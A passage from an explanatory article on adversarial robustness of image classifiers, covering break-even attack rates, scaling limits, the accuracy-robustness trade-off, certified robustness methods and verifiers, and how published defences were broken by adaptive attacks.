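5.82 × (1 − p) = 73.71 × p

which gives p = 5.82 / (5.82 + 73.71), or about 7.3%. Above that share the hardened model makes fewer errors. The MeanSparse model's original score of 75.28% leads to the same 7.3%, because the break-even point depends much more on the small loss of clean accuracy than on the last few points of robustness.

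The calculation so far treats all errors as equally bad. If an error on an attacked input costs *k* times as much as one on an ordinary input, the 73.71 is multiplied by *k*:

| Cost of an error on an attacked input, relative to one on an ordinary input | Break-even share of attacks |
|---|---|
| One tenth | 44% |
| Equal | 7.3% |
| 10 times | 0.8% |
| 100 times | 0.08% |

A face-recognition lock belongs near the bottom of this table, since letting in a thief is much worse than making the owner try again. A spam filter may belong near the top, because losing a job offer may do much more harm than letting one disguised advertisement into the inbox.

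Other datasets and models move the point as well. These are the figures for equal costs, again assuming that attacks always fool the best ordinary model. The RobustBench entry for CIFAR-100 is its current leader, and the ImageNet model is the most robust in Bunzel's list:

| Test and hardened model | Clean | Robust | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.7% | 73.7% | 7.3% |
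| CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues | 95.8% | 75.0% | 4.8% |
| ImageNet, MeanSparse model | 78.8% | 62.1% | 16% |
| CIFAR-100, RobustBench leader | 75.2% | 42.7% | 33% |
| CIFAR-100, Wu and colleagues | 82.5% | 44.1% | 24% |

(The ImageNet model's robust accuracy comes from AutoAttack, which overrated MeanSparse on CIFAR-10, so its break-even share may be somewhat higher.)

A less robust model can be the better choice. MixedNUTS, a hybrid on the RobustBench list, has 95.19% clean accuracy and 69.71% robust accuracy. It makes fewer errors than the ordinary model when more than about 5.8% of inputs are attacks, and fewer than Bartoldson's model when less than about 27% are. Between those two shares it makes the fewest errors of the three, although it is less robust than Bartoldson's. Wu's model has higher clean and robust accuracy than both MixedNUTS and Bartoldson's.

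A defender should also compare a hardened model with the ordinary model they would otherwise use. RobustBench's ordinary network, a WideResNet-28-10, has 94.78% clean accuracy. Bartoldson's model matches its overall accuracy when 1.5% of inputs are attacked, and Wu's is more accurate even with no attacks. But this comparison unfairly favours hardening, because the ordinary network was smaller and was trained without generated images.

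In practice the hard part is estimating p, which can change as attackers send more inputs when their attacks work or give up when they don't.

### What more computation would buy

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether larger networks and more images would close the gap. They adversarially trained WideResNets of 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images, then fitted a formula to the results:

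loss = 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 / D^0.23 + 0.48

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The loss is that of TRADES, which mixes performance on clean and attacked images. This version of the formula is for hypothetical generated images of perfect quality. A second fit turns the loss into accuracy under attack:

accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss

Progress is slow because the exponents are small. Halving the first term takes about 18 times as many parameters, and halving the second takes about 20 times as many images. The last term is constant, so even with an infinitely large network and infinitely many perfect images, the loss would be 0.48 and the accuracy about 90%.

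The full formula accounts for the imperfections of real generators. With images from the best generator in the study, the constant rises to about 0.56, which puts the accuracy ceiling near 84%. For the team's best network, with 366 million parameters and 500 million training samples, the formula predicts a loss of about 0.70 and an accuracy of 73.6%. Its measured accuracy under AutoAttack was 73.71%. The close match is partly luck, because the team fitted the formula with a weaker attack that gives scores about a point higher, and mixed real photographs into the final training run. Still, the constant makes up four fifths of that network's predicted loss, and neither more parameters nor more images of the same quality would remove it.

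The formula also helps divide a fixed amount of computation between model size and training images. The previous record holder had 267 million parameters and, according to the fit, too few training images for its size. A network of 79 million parameters, trained on more images with the same amount of computation, scored about one point higher.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that human-level robustness, which they put at about 90%, would take roughly 10^30 operations even with unlimited CIFAR-10 data. That would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the day. Their own best run took a little over 10^21 operations, so the estimate extrapolates over nearly nine orders of magnitude, from one family of networks and one training method. The exact number is therefore unreliable, but the size of the gap is a strong reason to think that scaling up the present method won't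 be enough. The team concludes that the field needs better algorithms and designs.

Later results are consistent with this. Wu's smaller transformer, with a third of the parameters, scored 71.3%, compared with 70.7% for the WideResNet that led in early 2023. Reaching 75.0%, about 1.3 points above Bartoldson's best network, took a larger transformer and five times as many passes through the data.

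Model size seems to help more against changes that aren't optimised to fool the model. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that each tenfold increase in parameters lowered the attack success rate by about 13 points across many image models. But the attacks were random perturbations, masks and ordinary image corruptions, and random changes differ greatly from worst-case ones.

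### Attacked images that no longer fit their labels

One possible reason the ceiling is below 100% is that some attacks really change an image's class. To check, three members of Bartoldson's team and the language model GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 attacked test images that had fooled the best network. The three people got about 64% right on average, and GPT-4 got 44%. If people also labelled correctly the 7,371 images that the network got right, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.5%, close to the ceiling in the formula.

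The people also labelled the unaltered images, and their scores imply that they got more than one in ten of those wrong too. CIFAR-10 pictures are tiny, and some are hard to make out even when unaltered. The errors on the altered images therefore don't show that a tenth of them had lost their label. The team used a stricter test, which counted an image as valid if at least two of the four labellers got it right, or if one did so with high confidence. This rule made 727 images invalid, or 7.3% of the test set.

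Some of the invalid images were just unclear, but in 39% of them, most people gave the same wrong label as the network because the attack had produced what looked like a different animal or vehicle. Excluding all the invalid images raised the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5% and the estimate for people to 96.5%.

Three labellers from the research group are a very small sample, and the test was easier for them than for the network because the attack searched only for changes that would fool the network. A fair comparison would probably lower the human score. Even so, the study found that changes within the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 preserve the correct label for most CIFAR-10 pictures but not all of them, and on the rest the benchmark counts a sensible answer as an error.

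### Is the conflict built in?

Invalid images can explain only part of the missing accuracy, and they don't explain why hardening makes a model worse on unaltered pictures. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argued that this trade-off may come from the data. They built a task in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust.

The label in this task is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time. The rest, say 10,000 of them, are weak. Each has a mean of 0.03 when the label is +1 and −0.03 when it is −1, plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single weak feature is nearly useless, but the average of all 10,000 has noise with a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. An ordinary classifier will rely on that average. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06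 can then move the average from around 0.03 to around −0.03, or the reverse, which makes the classifier wrong 99.9% of the time.

A shift of 0.06 can't reverse the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only that one is right 95% of the time with or without an attack. When the strong feature points to +1 and the average of the weak ones to −1, a classifier can't distinguish an input whose strong feature is wrong, as it is 5% of the time, from one whose weak features an attacker has shifted. If it follows the strong feature in a fifth of such cases, it loses 1 percentage point of clean accuracy (a fifth of 5%) and withstands attacks on 19% of inputs (a fifth of 95%). Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier can improve on this trade-off, so one with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy here, however much data it learns from.

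Ilyas and colleagues took up the idea for real images in 2019, arguing that adversarial examples exploit features that do predict the label but that a small change can reverse. On this view, a hardened network loses clean accuracy because it has to do without features that an ordinary network correctly uses. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, found such features in image data. They kept only the directions along which the images hardly vary, so that a tiny change could erase the difference between any two images. Ordinary classifiers still did very well on this reduced data.

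Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that the conflict is not inevitable. The two classes overlap in the task above. Yang and colleagues measured how far apart the classes are in real datasets, using the ℓ∞ distance between the closest two training pictures with different labels. On CIFAR-10 this distance was 0.212, nearly seven times the usual ε of 8/255. In a collection of photographed house numbers it was about three times ε, after they removed three duplicate or very noisy examples.

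If the classes are at least 2r apart, a robust and accurate classifier must exist. One such classifier gives each input the label of the nearest class. An unaltered picture is at distance zero from its own class and at least 2r from every other. If an attacker moves it by less than r, it is still less than r from its own class and more than r from the others, so its label does not change. For CIFAR-10, r would be about 27/255, more than three times the change that the standard test allows attackers to make.

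Yang and colleagues point out a gap in their own argument. They measured distances only between pictures in a dataset, and other pictures from different classes could be closer together. The nearest-class rule also requires every member of each class, but a network is trained on only some of them. Yang and colleagues found that hardened networks did much better on their training examples than on new pictures. The researchers attribute this to the training methods, and found that dropout, a standard technique against overfitting, narrowed the difference.

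So a robust classifier can exist even when there is too little data to learn it. Schmidt and colleagues had argued in 2018 that robust learning may need much more data than ordinary learning, and Prach and Lampert prove an extreme version. Suppose there are 50,000 training examples, each with 22 features that are randomly +1 or −1, and an arbitrary rule assigns a label to each of the roughly 4.2 million combinations. A classifier can get perfect accuracy by reading a 23rd feature that also gives the label, but this feature's value is so small that an attacker can set it to zero. The classifier must then use the other 22 features, and the training data covers at most 1.2% of their combinations. Its accuracy on the rest is no better than chance on average over all such rules, which puts its average robust accuracy below 51%, even though a perfectly robust classifier exists for each rule.

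Real pictures follow more regular rules than this, and the experiments suggest a milder form of the same problem. Prach and Lampert found that more training data reliably raised robust accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Their robust networks could also fit the training set robustly, so capacity was not the limiting factor. Wu and colleagues' transformer, tested with 40-step PGD, had 77% clean and 57% robust accuracy when trained only on the original CIFAR-10 pictures. Training with nine generated images for every real one raised these to 94% and 74%. If the conflict in Tsipras's example were the main obstacle, more data should not have raised both so much.

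Wu and colleagues also varied β, the weight that TRADES gives to robustness. Raising it from 2 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 95.2% to 93.1%, as expected, but it also slightly lowered robust accuracy, from 71.2% to 70.7%.

A newer explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents more features than it has internal dimensions by letting them overlap, and an attacker can exploit the overlap to activate one feature through others. Huang and colleagues cite work by Gorton and Lewis in which adversarial training made a network's features easier to separate, and they report the same effect from the additions that improved robustness in their own ImageNet networks. This is only a correlation so far, and it is compatible with a shortage of data, since a network trained on too few examples may also arrange its features poorly.

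According to Yang and colleagues, a change of 8/255 is far too small to turn any CIFAR-10 picture into a picture of another class in the dataset. Yet Bartoldson's labellers saw another class in some pictures changed by that much. More data cannot settle this disagreement. Both findings can be true, because a picture can look like a dog without being close, pixel by pixel, to any photograph of a dog. If such a picture started as a horse, the nearest-class rule would still call it a horse. The rule would get full marks on the benchmark even though most people would say its answer was wrong.

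## Proving that no allowed attack succeeds

A better attack than AutoAttack might lower the 73.7% robust accuracy of Bartoldson's network, and no number of failed attacks can show that a better one doesn't exist. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) attacked an image of a handwritten 8 with 200 steps of PGD from ten starting points, allowing changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, and the network still classified it as an 8. An exhaustive search then found an allowed change that made the network classify it as a 2.

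A certificate is a proof that no change in S alters the model's label for a given input. The program that looks for this proof, called a verifier, calculates an upper bound on the worst-case loss, whereas an attack gives only a lower bound.

Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which a verifier proves that no allowed attack succeeds. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) points out that accuracy under attack can never be lower than this. Certified accuracy is therefore a lower bound on true robust accuracy, and accuracy under attack is an upper bound. In a comparison in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025), one CIFAR-10 network had 65.9% accuracy under attack with changes of up to 2/255, and a certified accuracy of 62.7%. For the 3.2% of images that make up the difference, there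 was neither a successful attack nor a proof.

### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation, or IBP, replaces every number in the network with a range that is sure to contain it. Take a network with two inputs and two hidden units:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

score = h₁ − 2h₂ − 0.1

The correct label is +1, which needs a positive score. For the input (0.6, 0.4), the score is 0.5. Now let an attacker move each input by up to 0.1:

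| Quantity | No attack | Interval bound | True range |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.6 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| x₂ | 0.4 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| h₁ | 1.0 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| h₂ | 0.2 | 0 to 0.4 | 0 to 0.4 |
| Score | 0.5 | −0.1 to 1.1 | 0.1 to 0.9 |

The lower bound on the score combines the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂, which gives 0.8 − 2 × 0.4 − 0.1 = −0.1. But h₁ is only 0.8 when x₁ is 0.5, and h₂ is only 0.4 when x₁ is 0.7, so no input produces both. The label is safe, but the intervals fail to prove it. They can prove safety only for changes of up to about 0.083, although the label is safe up to 0.125.

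Depth makes this worse, because each layer starts from ranges that already include impossible combinations. Suppose one layer turns *a* and *b* into *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*, and the next computes half the sum and half the difference of those results. The second layer restores *a* and *b* exactly, but their intervals are now twice as wide. After ten such pairs of layers, the intervals are 1,024 times as wide as they were at the start, although the values are still *a* and *b*.

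### Training on the upper bound

Gowal and colleagues made these loose bounds useful by training the network to suit them. The intervals give a lowest and a highest value for each logit. If the correct label's logit takes its lowest value and all the others take their highest, the resulting cross-entropy is at least as high as the true worst-case loss. IBP training lowers this upper bound, whereas PGD training lowers a loss that may underestimate the worst case.

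The full training loss is

κ × (ordinary loss) + (1 − κ) × (loss from the interval bounds)

Training starts with κ = 1 and ε = 0, then gradually lowers κ to ½ and raises ε to its target. According to *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2019), the result is sensitive to this schedule, and finding a good one for a new dataset can take many experiments. Calculating the bounds takes only about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network. On a small MNIST network, an epoch took 3.5 seconds with IBP and 8.5 seconds with seven-step PGD.

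During training, the network adapts until the crude interval bound is nearly exact. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, interval bounds alone could not rule out an error on 68.44% of test images. A far slower exact solver, given ten minutes per image, lowered that only to 67.96%. At ε = 2/255 the interval bounds were looser, and the solver lowered the figure from 55.88% to 49.98%.

Training a network to be provably robust lowers its accuracy on unaltered images. In the 2025 comparison, an IBP network classified only 48.9% of them correctly. Its certified accuracy at 8/255 was 35.3% and its accuracy under attack was 35.4%, so its true robust accuracy is known almost exactly.

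A later method, MTL-IBP, mixes the loss from an attack, which may underestimate the worst case, with the loss from interval bounds, which may overestimate it. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives results for networks trained this way. At a radius of 8/255, the better network had 57.2% clean accuracy and 35.5% certified accuracy, compared with 32.0% certified accuracy for Gowal's network in 2018. That is slow progress for eight years, though 35.5% isn't the record. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) calls a different family, Lipschitz-based networks, the unquestioned leaders at this radius.

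### Exact verifiers

More precise verifiers track how each unit depends on the inputs. In the small example, neither sum inside a ReLU can go below zero, so the score simplifies to −x₁ + 3x₂ − 0.1, and its minimum is exactly 0.1. When a ReLU could be either on or off, the verifier encloses its output between straight lines. If the resulting bound is too loose, the verifier splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case and bounds each separately, a method called branch and bound. Given enough time, this method settles every verification question for a ReLU network, but *n* undecided units can produce 2ⁿ cases.

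*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reported that exact methods could handle networks of up to about 100,000 activations (unit outputs). At the 2026 competition, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 test properties of VGG-16, an ImageNet network with 138 million parameters. These properties ranged from changes to a single pixel to ℓ∞ changes to all 150,528 input values. Ladner and colleagues do not give the sizes of the changes, and a network of any size is easy to verify if the changes are small enough.

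How hard a network is to verify can depend more on its architecture than on its size. One test used two small vision transformers, each with fewer than 80,000 parameters, and let the attacker change each pixel value by at most 1/255. The organisers had removed the images that a simple method could prove robust. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the remaining 200 robust, within 100 seconds each.

Certified accuracy can also understate true robust accuracy when the verifier runs out of time. Of the two MTL-IBP networks trained for 2/255, the narrower had 66.0% certified accuracy and the wider 60.3%. But with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 6.6% of images for the narrower network and 14.3% for the wider one. The wider network's true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 60.3% to 74.6%, so it may be the more robust of the two.

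### Networks with a built-in limit

The Lipschitz constant K of a model is the most its score can change per unit of change in the input. If the score is 0.9 and K is 2.29, as it is for the linear model w under the ℓ2 norm, no change shorter than 0.9 / 2.29 = 0.39 can flip the label. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) note in *Lipschitz Thinking* that such a certificate takes only one pass through the network.

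For a deep network, multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a valid K, but it is usually far too large to be useful. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids this by building layers from orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without stretching it, and from other operations that can't increase distances. K is then at most 1 however many layers there are.

This made certified networks of up to two billion parameters possible, but the gain from size was small. On ImageNet, certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 was 41.2%, compared with 40.7% for a 2025 network of 86 million parameters that had also trained on generated images.

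### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works with any classifier, because the proof makes no assumptions about what is inside it. Cohen and colleagues add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value of the input. The smoothed classifier's answer is the label that the original classifier is most likely to give to such noisy copies. Let pA be the probability of that label and pB the probability of the runner-up. The smoothed classifier keeps its answer after any change with an ℓ2 length below

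R = σ/2 × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that has a share p of the area under the standard bell curve to its left. It is 0 for p = 0.5, 1.28 for p = 0.9 and −1.28 for p = 0.1.

The proof is easiest to picture with two labels. An attack moves the whole cloud of noisy copies in one direction. Of all classifiers with the same pA, the one that loses the most votes has a flat boundary perpendicular to that direction. This boundary lies σ × Φ⁻¹(pA) from the centre of the cloud, and the majority label stays the same until the attack moves the centre across it. Because pB is 1 − pA with two labels, the formula gives exactly this distance. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from the probabilities alone.

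With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and changing each by *c* gives a change of length *c* × √3,072, or about 55.4*c*. A radius of 0.64 therefore covers a uniform change of only about 3/255. Covering the usual 8/255 requires a radius of 1.74, so pA must be about 0.99975 at this noise level.

No one can calculate pA exactly for a neural network, so the certificate uses an estimate from a sample. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses 100 noisy copies of the input to pick the likely top class and 10,000 fresh ones to estimate pA. It then takes a lower confidence bound that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high. If the classifier assigns 9,000 of the 10,000 copies to that class, the bound is about 0.89. With σ = 0.5, this gives a radius of 0.61, compared with 0.64 if pA were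 known to be 0.9. If the bound is below one half, the classifier abstains.

Even if all 10,000 copies agree, the bound is 0.9993 and the radius about 1.60, short of the 1.74 needed to prove safety against every change of up to 8/255. At σ = 0.5, reaching that radius would take about 27,000 copies, all with the same label.

The deployed system must also sample noisy copies of each input, because the guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original. Predicting a label takes fewer copies than certifying a radius, but it still takes many passes through the model instead of one. Some systems use a diffusion model to remove the noise before classifying the input. In the ImageNet tests in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026), these systems still had the best certified accuracy, but they took 9 to 12 times as long as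 the method the paper proposes.

Noise also makes pictures harder to classify. Cohen's ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.25 had 67% clean accuracy and 49% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5. With σ = 1, it had 12% certified accuracy at a radius of 3, but clean accuracy fell to 44%.

### Certified accuracy in 2026

Certified accuracies mean little without their norm and radius. The last column converts each ℓ2 radius into the largest equal change to every value that it covers:

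| Dataset and method | Radius | Clean | Certified | Equal change to every value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, MTL-IBP | ℓ∞, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 2/255 |
| CIFAR-10, MTL-IBP | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 8/255 |
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt | ℓ2, 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% | 0.6/255 |
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt | ℓ2, 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% | 1.9/255 |
| CIFAR-10, HyCAS | ℓ2, 0.75 | 85.4% | 44.3% | 3.5/255 |
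| ImageNet, LipNeXt | ℓ2, 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% | 0.1/255 |
| ImageNet, LipNeXt | ℓ2, 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% | 0.7/255 |
| ImageNet, HyCAS | ℓ2, 1.5 | 72.3% | 32.7% | 1/255 |

*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) introduces HyCAS, a noise-based method that had the best certified accuracy of the methods tested. In Hu and colleagues' comparison, LipNeXt has higher certified accuracy than the other Lipschitz-based networks at nearly every radius. On ImageNet, smoothing still does much better at larger radii. Cohen's 2019 classifier certified 37% of images at a radius of 1, while LipNeXt certifies 22.4%. But LipNeXt needs only one pass, and its certificates have no sampling error.

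### When a proof is worth the price

At an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, Bartoldson's network has 93.7% clean accuracy and 73.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, while the MTL-IBP network has 57.2% clean accuracy and 35.5% certified accuracy. The MTL-IBP network would be the better choice only if a future attack cut Bartoldson's 73.7% by more than half. Many defences have lost that much accuracy, but stronger attacks have lowered the accuracy of Mądry's 2017 CIFAR-10 network by only about three percentage points, so for sorting photographs the proof isn't worth the loss of accuracy.

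Proof takes much less computation for a small network with a few meaningful inputs. One test in the competition uses 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions. Each has five inputs and 300 units, and S can be a whole range of flight situations instead of a small region around one example. With a limit of 116 seconds per property, three tools settled all 186, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to the other 47. A counterexample would be as useful to an engineer as a proof.

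A certificate can also help with a single decision. Suppose an attacker may have altered a picture by up to ε before the system received it. If the system can certify that every picture within ε of the one it received gets the same label, the original would have got that label too. An operator could accept certified labels automatically and send the rest to a person. A certified label may still be wrong, since the certificate shows only that the attack didn't change it.

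### What a proof leaves out

A proof for one perturbation set may offer little protection outside it. BRONet, the network proposed in the 2025 comparison, had 70.6% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, but its accuracy was 21.0% under an attack with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. Protecting against tape on road signs requires a different proof. *CertMask* (2025) offers one for ImageNet pictures, covering any square patch that takes up 1% to 3% of the picture.

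The set of allowed inputs can also describe the problem poorly. One test in the competition concerns classifiers for sentences, such as questions about whether a chatbot is human. Its designers generated rewordings of each sentence, turned each one into a list of 30 numbers, and took the smallest box that contained them all. A new rewording could fall outside the box, so a proof could miss a real attack. Many points inside the box may match no sentence, so a counterexample might be an input that nobody could type.

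A proof can also fail in practice because it usually concerns exact arithmetic, while computers round. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 in that order, and 1 if the subtraction comes first. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) used such errors to find counterexamples to the results of two verifiers. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect the order and precision of a machine's calculations and change their behaviour accordingly. Every verifier they tested could be misled. An ordinary network is unlikely to do this by accident, but a supplier could plant such behaviour.

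Verifiers have ordinary bugs too. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, including one from α,β-CROWN. (The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although its developers created it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code.)

False proofs are especially hard to catch because the rules don't require a tool to supply a proof that another program can check. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported all 200 images safe and received full marks. The organisers of that test had removed nearly all images with known adversarial examples, so it was unlikely to expose a false proof. ACT gave ten wrong or unsupported answers elsewhere. Ladner and colleagues name checkable proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition.

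## Testing whether a hardened model holds

Most hardened image classifiers come without a proof of robustness. Their developers report accuracy under some attack, and if the attack is weak, that figure can be far higher than the true robust accuracy. Since 2017, researchers have repeatedly attacked published defences again and cut reported accuracies of 50% or more to almost zero. Many of those defences had made damaging inputs harder to find but no less common.

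### How a defence can hide gradients

Suppose the earlier linear model, w = (2, −1, 0.5), rounds every coordinate to the nearest 0.1 before calculating its score. The input (0.6, 0.4, 0.2) still scores 0.9, but the gradient is now zero because tiny changes to a coordinate don't affect the score. For example, 0.599 and 0.601 both round to 0.6. FGSM therefore doesn't change the input, and PGD stays at its starting point. A tester who relied on these attacks would almost always conclude that the model withstands changes of up to 0.3.

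Yet the input that fooled the original model, (0.3, 0.7, −0.1), also fools this one. Its coordinates are already multiples of 0.1, so rounding doesn't change them and the score is still −0.15. In what researchers call gradient masking, inputs that fool the model still exist, but following the gradient no longer leads to them.

An attacker who knows about the rounding can easily get past it. Leaving the rounding out of the gradient calculation gives 2, −1 and 0.5 as before, and a single FGSM step then reaches the bad input. The attacker can also estimate the slopes by making larger trial changes. For example, raising the first coordinate from 0.6 to 0.7 raises the score by 0.2, which gives a slope of 2. Random guessing also works eventually, since the model mislabels about one in 250 random points within the limit.

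*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways in which a defence's design can spoil the gradient. Rounding shatters the gradient, leaving it missing or wrong. Defences that use randomness, such as resizing each picture by a random amount, produce a different gradient every time, so a step that helps against one random draw may fail against the next. The attacker can average the gradient over many draws to get around this. Other defences run a network repeatedly, feeding each output back in. This amounts to a very deep network, whose gradient can shrink to nothing or grow out of control. The attacker can replace the loop with a simple approximation when calculating the gradient.

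### The record from 2017 to 2020

By 2017, many researchers had turned from classifying altered pictures correctly to detecting and rejecting them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten such detectors from seven papers. They considered an attacker who doesn't know there is a detector, one who knows its type but not its parameters, and one who knows both. For the last, they added a term to the attack's loss that penalises detection.

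Six of the ten detectors did much worse than reported even against an attacker who knew nothing about them. Against an attacker with full knowledge, five gave no protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple data. One detector had caught 99% of the adversarial examples from two simple attacks. Against the stronger Carlini–Wagner attack, it caught 81% and rejected 28% of ordinary pictures.

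Another detector relied on a statistical difference between ordinary and altered digits in MNIST. Carlini and Wagner traced this difference to the pixels at the edges of the images, which are almost always perfectly black in ordinary images but usually aren't in altered ones. An attacker could evade the detector by leaving those pixels unchanged. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose photographs have no such borders.

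The detector that held up best switches off random units in the network and rejects a picture if the answers vary too much. When Carlini and Wagner added this detector to their loss in the obvious way, it still caught 60% of the attacks. A tester who stopped there would have reported a strong defence, but when they averaged the loss over several fixed random draws, the attack succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 the changes had to be about five times as large as without the detector, though still too small to see.

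The common cause was that the developers had mostly tested their detectors on attacks that made no attempt to evade them.

The next year, Athalye and colleagues took the nine defences at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that offered no proof but claimed to withstand white-box attacks. Seven of them relied on masked gradients. Six of the seven fell completely, meaning that between 0% and 9% accuracy was left, and one fell partly. These are some of the results:

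| Defence | What it does | Accuracy in the developers' test | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Writes each brightness as a row of ones and zeros | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | Also trains on attacked pictures | 80% | 30% |
| Image transformations | Crops, compresses or rebuilds the picture | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing | Rescales and pads the picture at random | 32.8% | 0.0% |
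| PixelDefend | Uses an image generator to remove the attacker's changes | 46% | 9% |

(The defences faced different datasets and limits, so the table doesn't rank them.)

Of the seven defences, only Defense-GAN partly withstood the attack. It replaces each picture with a similar one from a generator, and the attack succeeded on 45% of MNIST digits. Zhang and colleagues wrote in a 2026 summary that all seven were circumvented, without mentioning that this one was only partly broken. Both defences with usable gradients used adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce their accuracy below what the developers had claimed. One was the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues.

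The problem with thermometer encoding was visible in its developers' own results. The network kept 80% accuracy under their white-box attack but only 67% on examples transferred from another network, so the white-box search must have been missing damaging inputs. Its final accuracy of 30% was also well below the 47% that Mądry's network kept without any encoding. The developers had trained the network against the same weak attack they used for testing, so it never learned to resist a strong one.

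By 2020 researchers had learned that a test needs an adaptive attack, and nearly every new defence came with one. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) showed in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that these attacks were usually inadequate. They chose thirteen defences from leading conferences to illustrate a range of ideas, and substantially lowered the accuracy or detection rate of every one. They published results for every defence they had chosen, so their success rate is not due to leaving out failures.

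One defence, k-Winners-Take-All, masks gradients on purpose. Each layer keeps only its largest values and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the picture can alter which values survive, so the loss changes abruptly and the gradient is valid only in a tiny region. Its developers reported 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 when they combined it with adversarial training, using attacks of 20 to 40 steps without restarts. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed the loss by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points around the current picture at each step, and their attack reduced accuracy to 0.16%.

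Another defence added noise to a picture and rejected it if the logits shifted in an unusual way. PGD tends to produce examples that the model classifies with unusually high confidence, and the Carlini–Wagner attack produces ones unusually close to the boundary between labels, so the detector caught many of both. Tramèr and colleagues searched for a change that made the picture's logits match those of an ordinary picture of something else, both with and without noise. The detection rate fell from a reported 71.4% to zero.

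Masking can also be accidental. One defence took the exponential of each output and then the logarithm of the result. The two operations cancel out mathematically, but computer rounding made the gradients unstable, and removing the step let attacks succeed.

Many of the developers had reused an adaptive attack that had beaten an earlier defence, without changing it to fit their own. Others maximised a loss that could be high even when the model made no error. None of the thirteen attacks needed a new technique, and all were simpler than the ones the developers had tried. Tramèr and colleagues add that some of the ideas behind the defences may still have merit, but nobody can tell until a strong adaptive attack has failed against them.

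### AutoAttack

A developer who tests their own defence has to choose an attack, a step size, a number of steps and a loss, and any bad choice raises the score. Croce and Hein found that even papers that tried to follow the published guidelines got this wrong. Their answer was AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with settings that stay the same for every model:

1. Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, for 100 steps.
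2. Auto-PGD with Croce and Hein's own loss, based on the gap between logits, aimed in turn at nine wrong labels. On CIFAR-10, that is all of them.
3. FAB, a gradient attack that looks for the smallest change that produces one of those nine labels.
4. Square Attack, which uses 5,000 queries and no gradients.

A picture counts towards robust accuracy only if the model still labels it correctly after all four attacks. The attacks have different weaknesses. The second loss still works when large logits make the gradient of cross-entropy vanish, and Square Attack can succeed when every gradient is useless.

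In one published CIFAR-10 model, the logits were so large that nearly every entry of the cross-entropy gradient was zero. Dividing all the logits by a constant made ordinary PGD far more effective.

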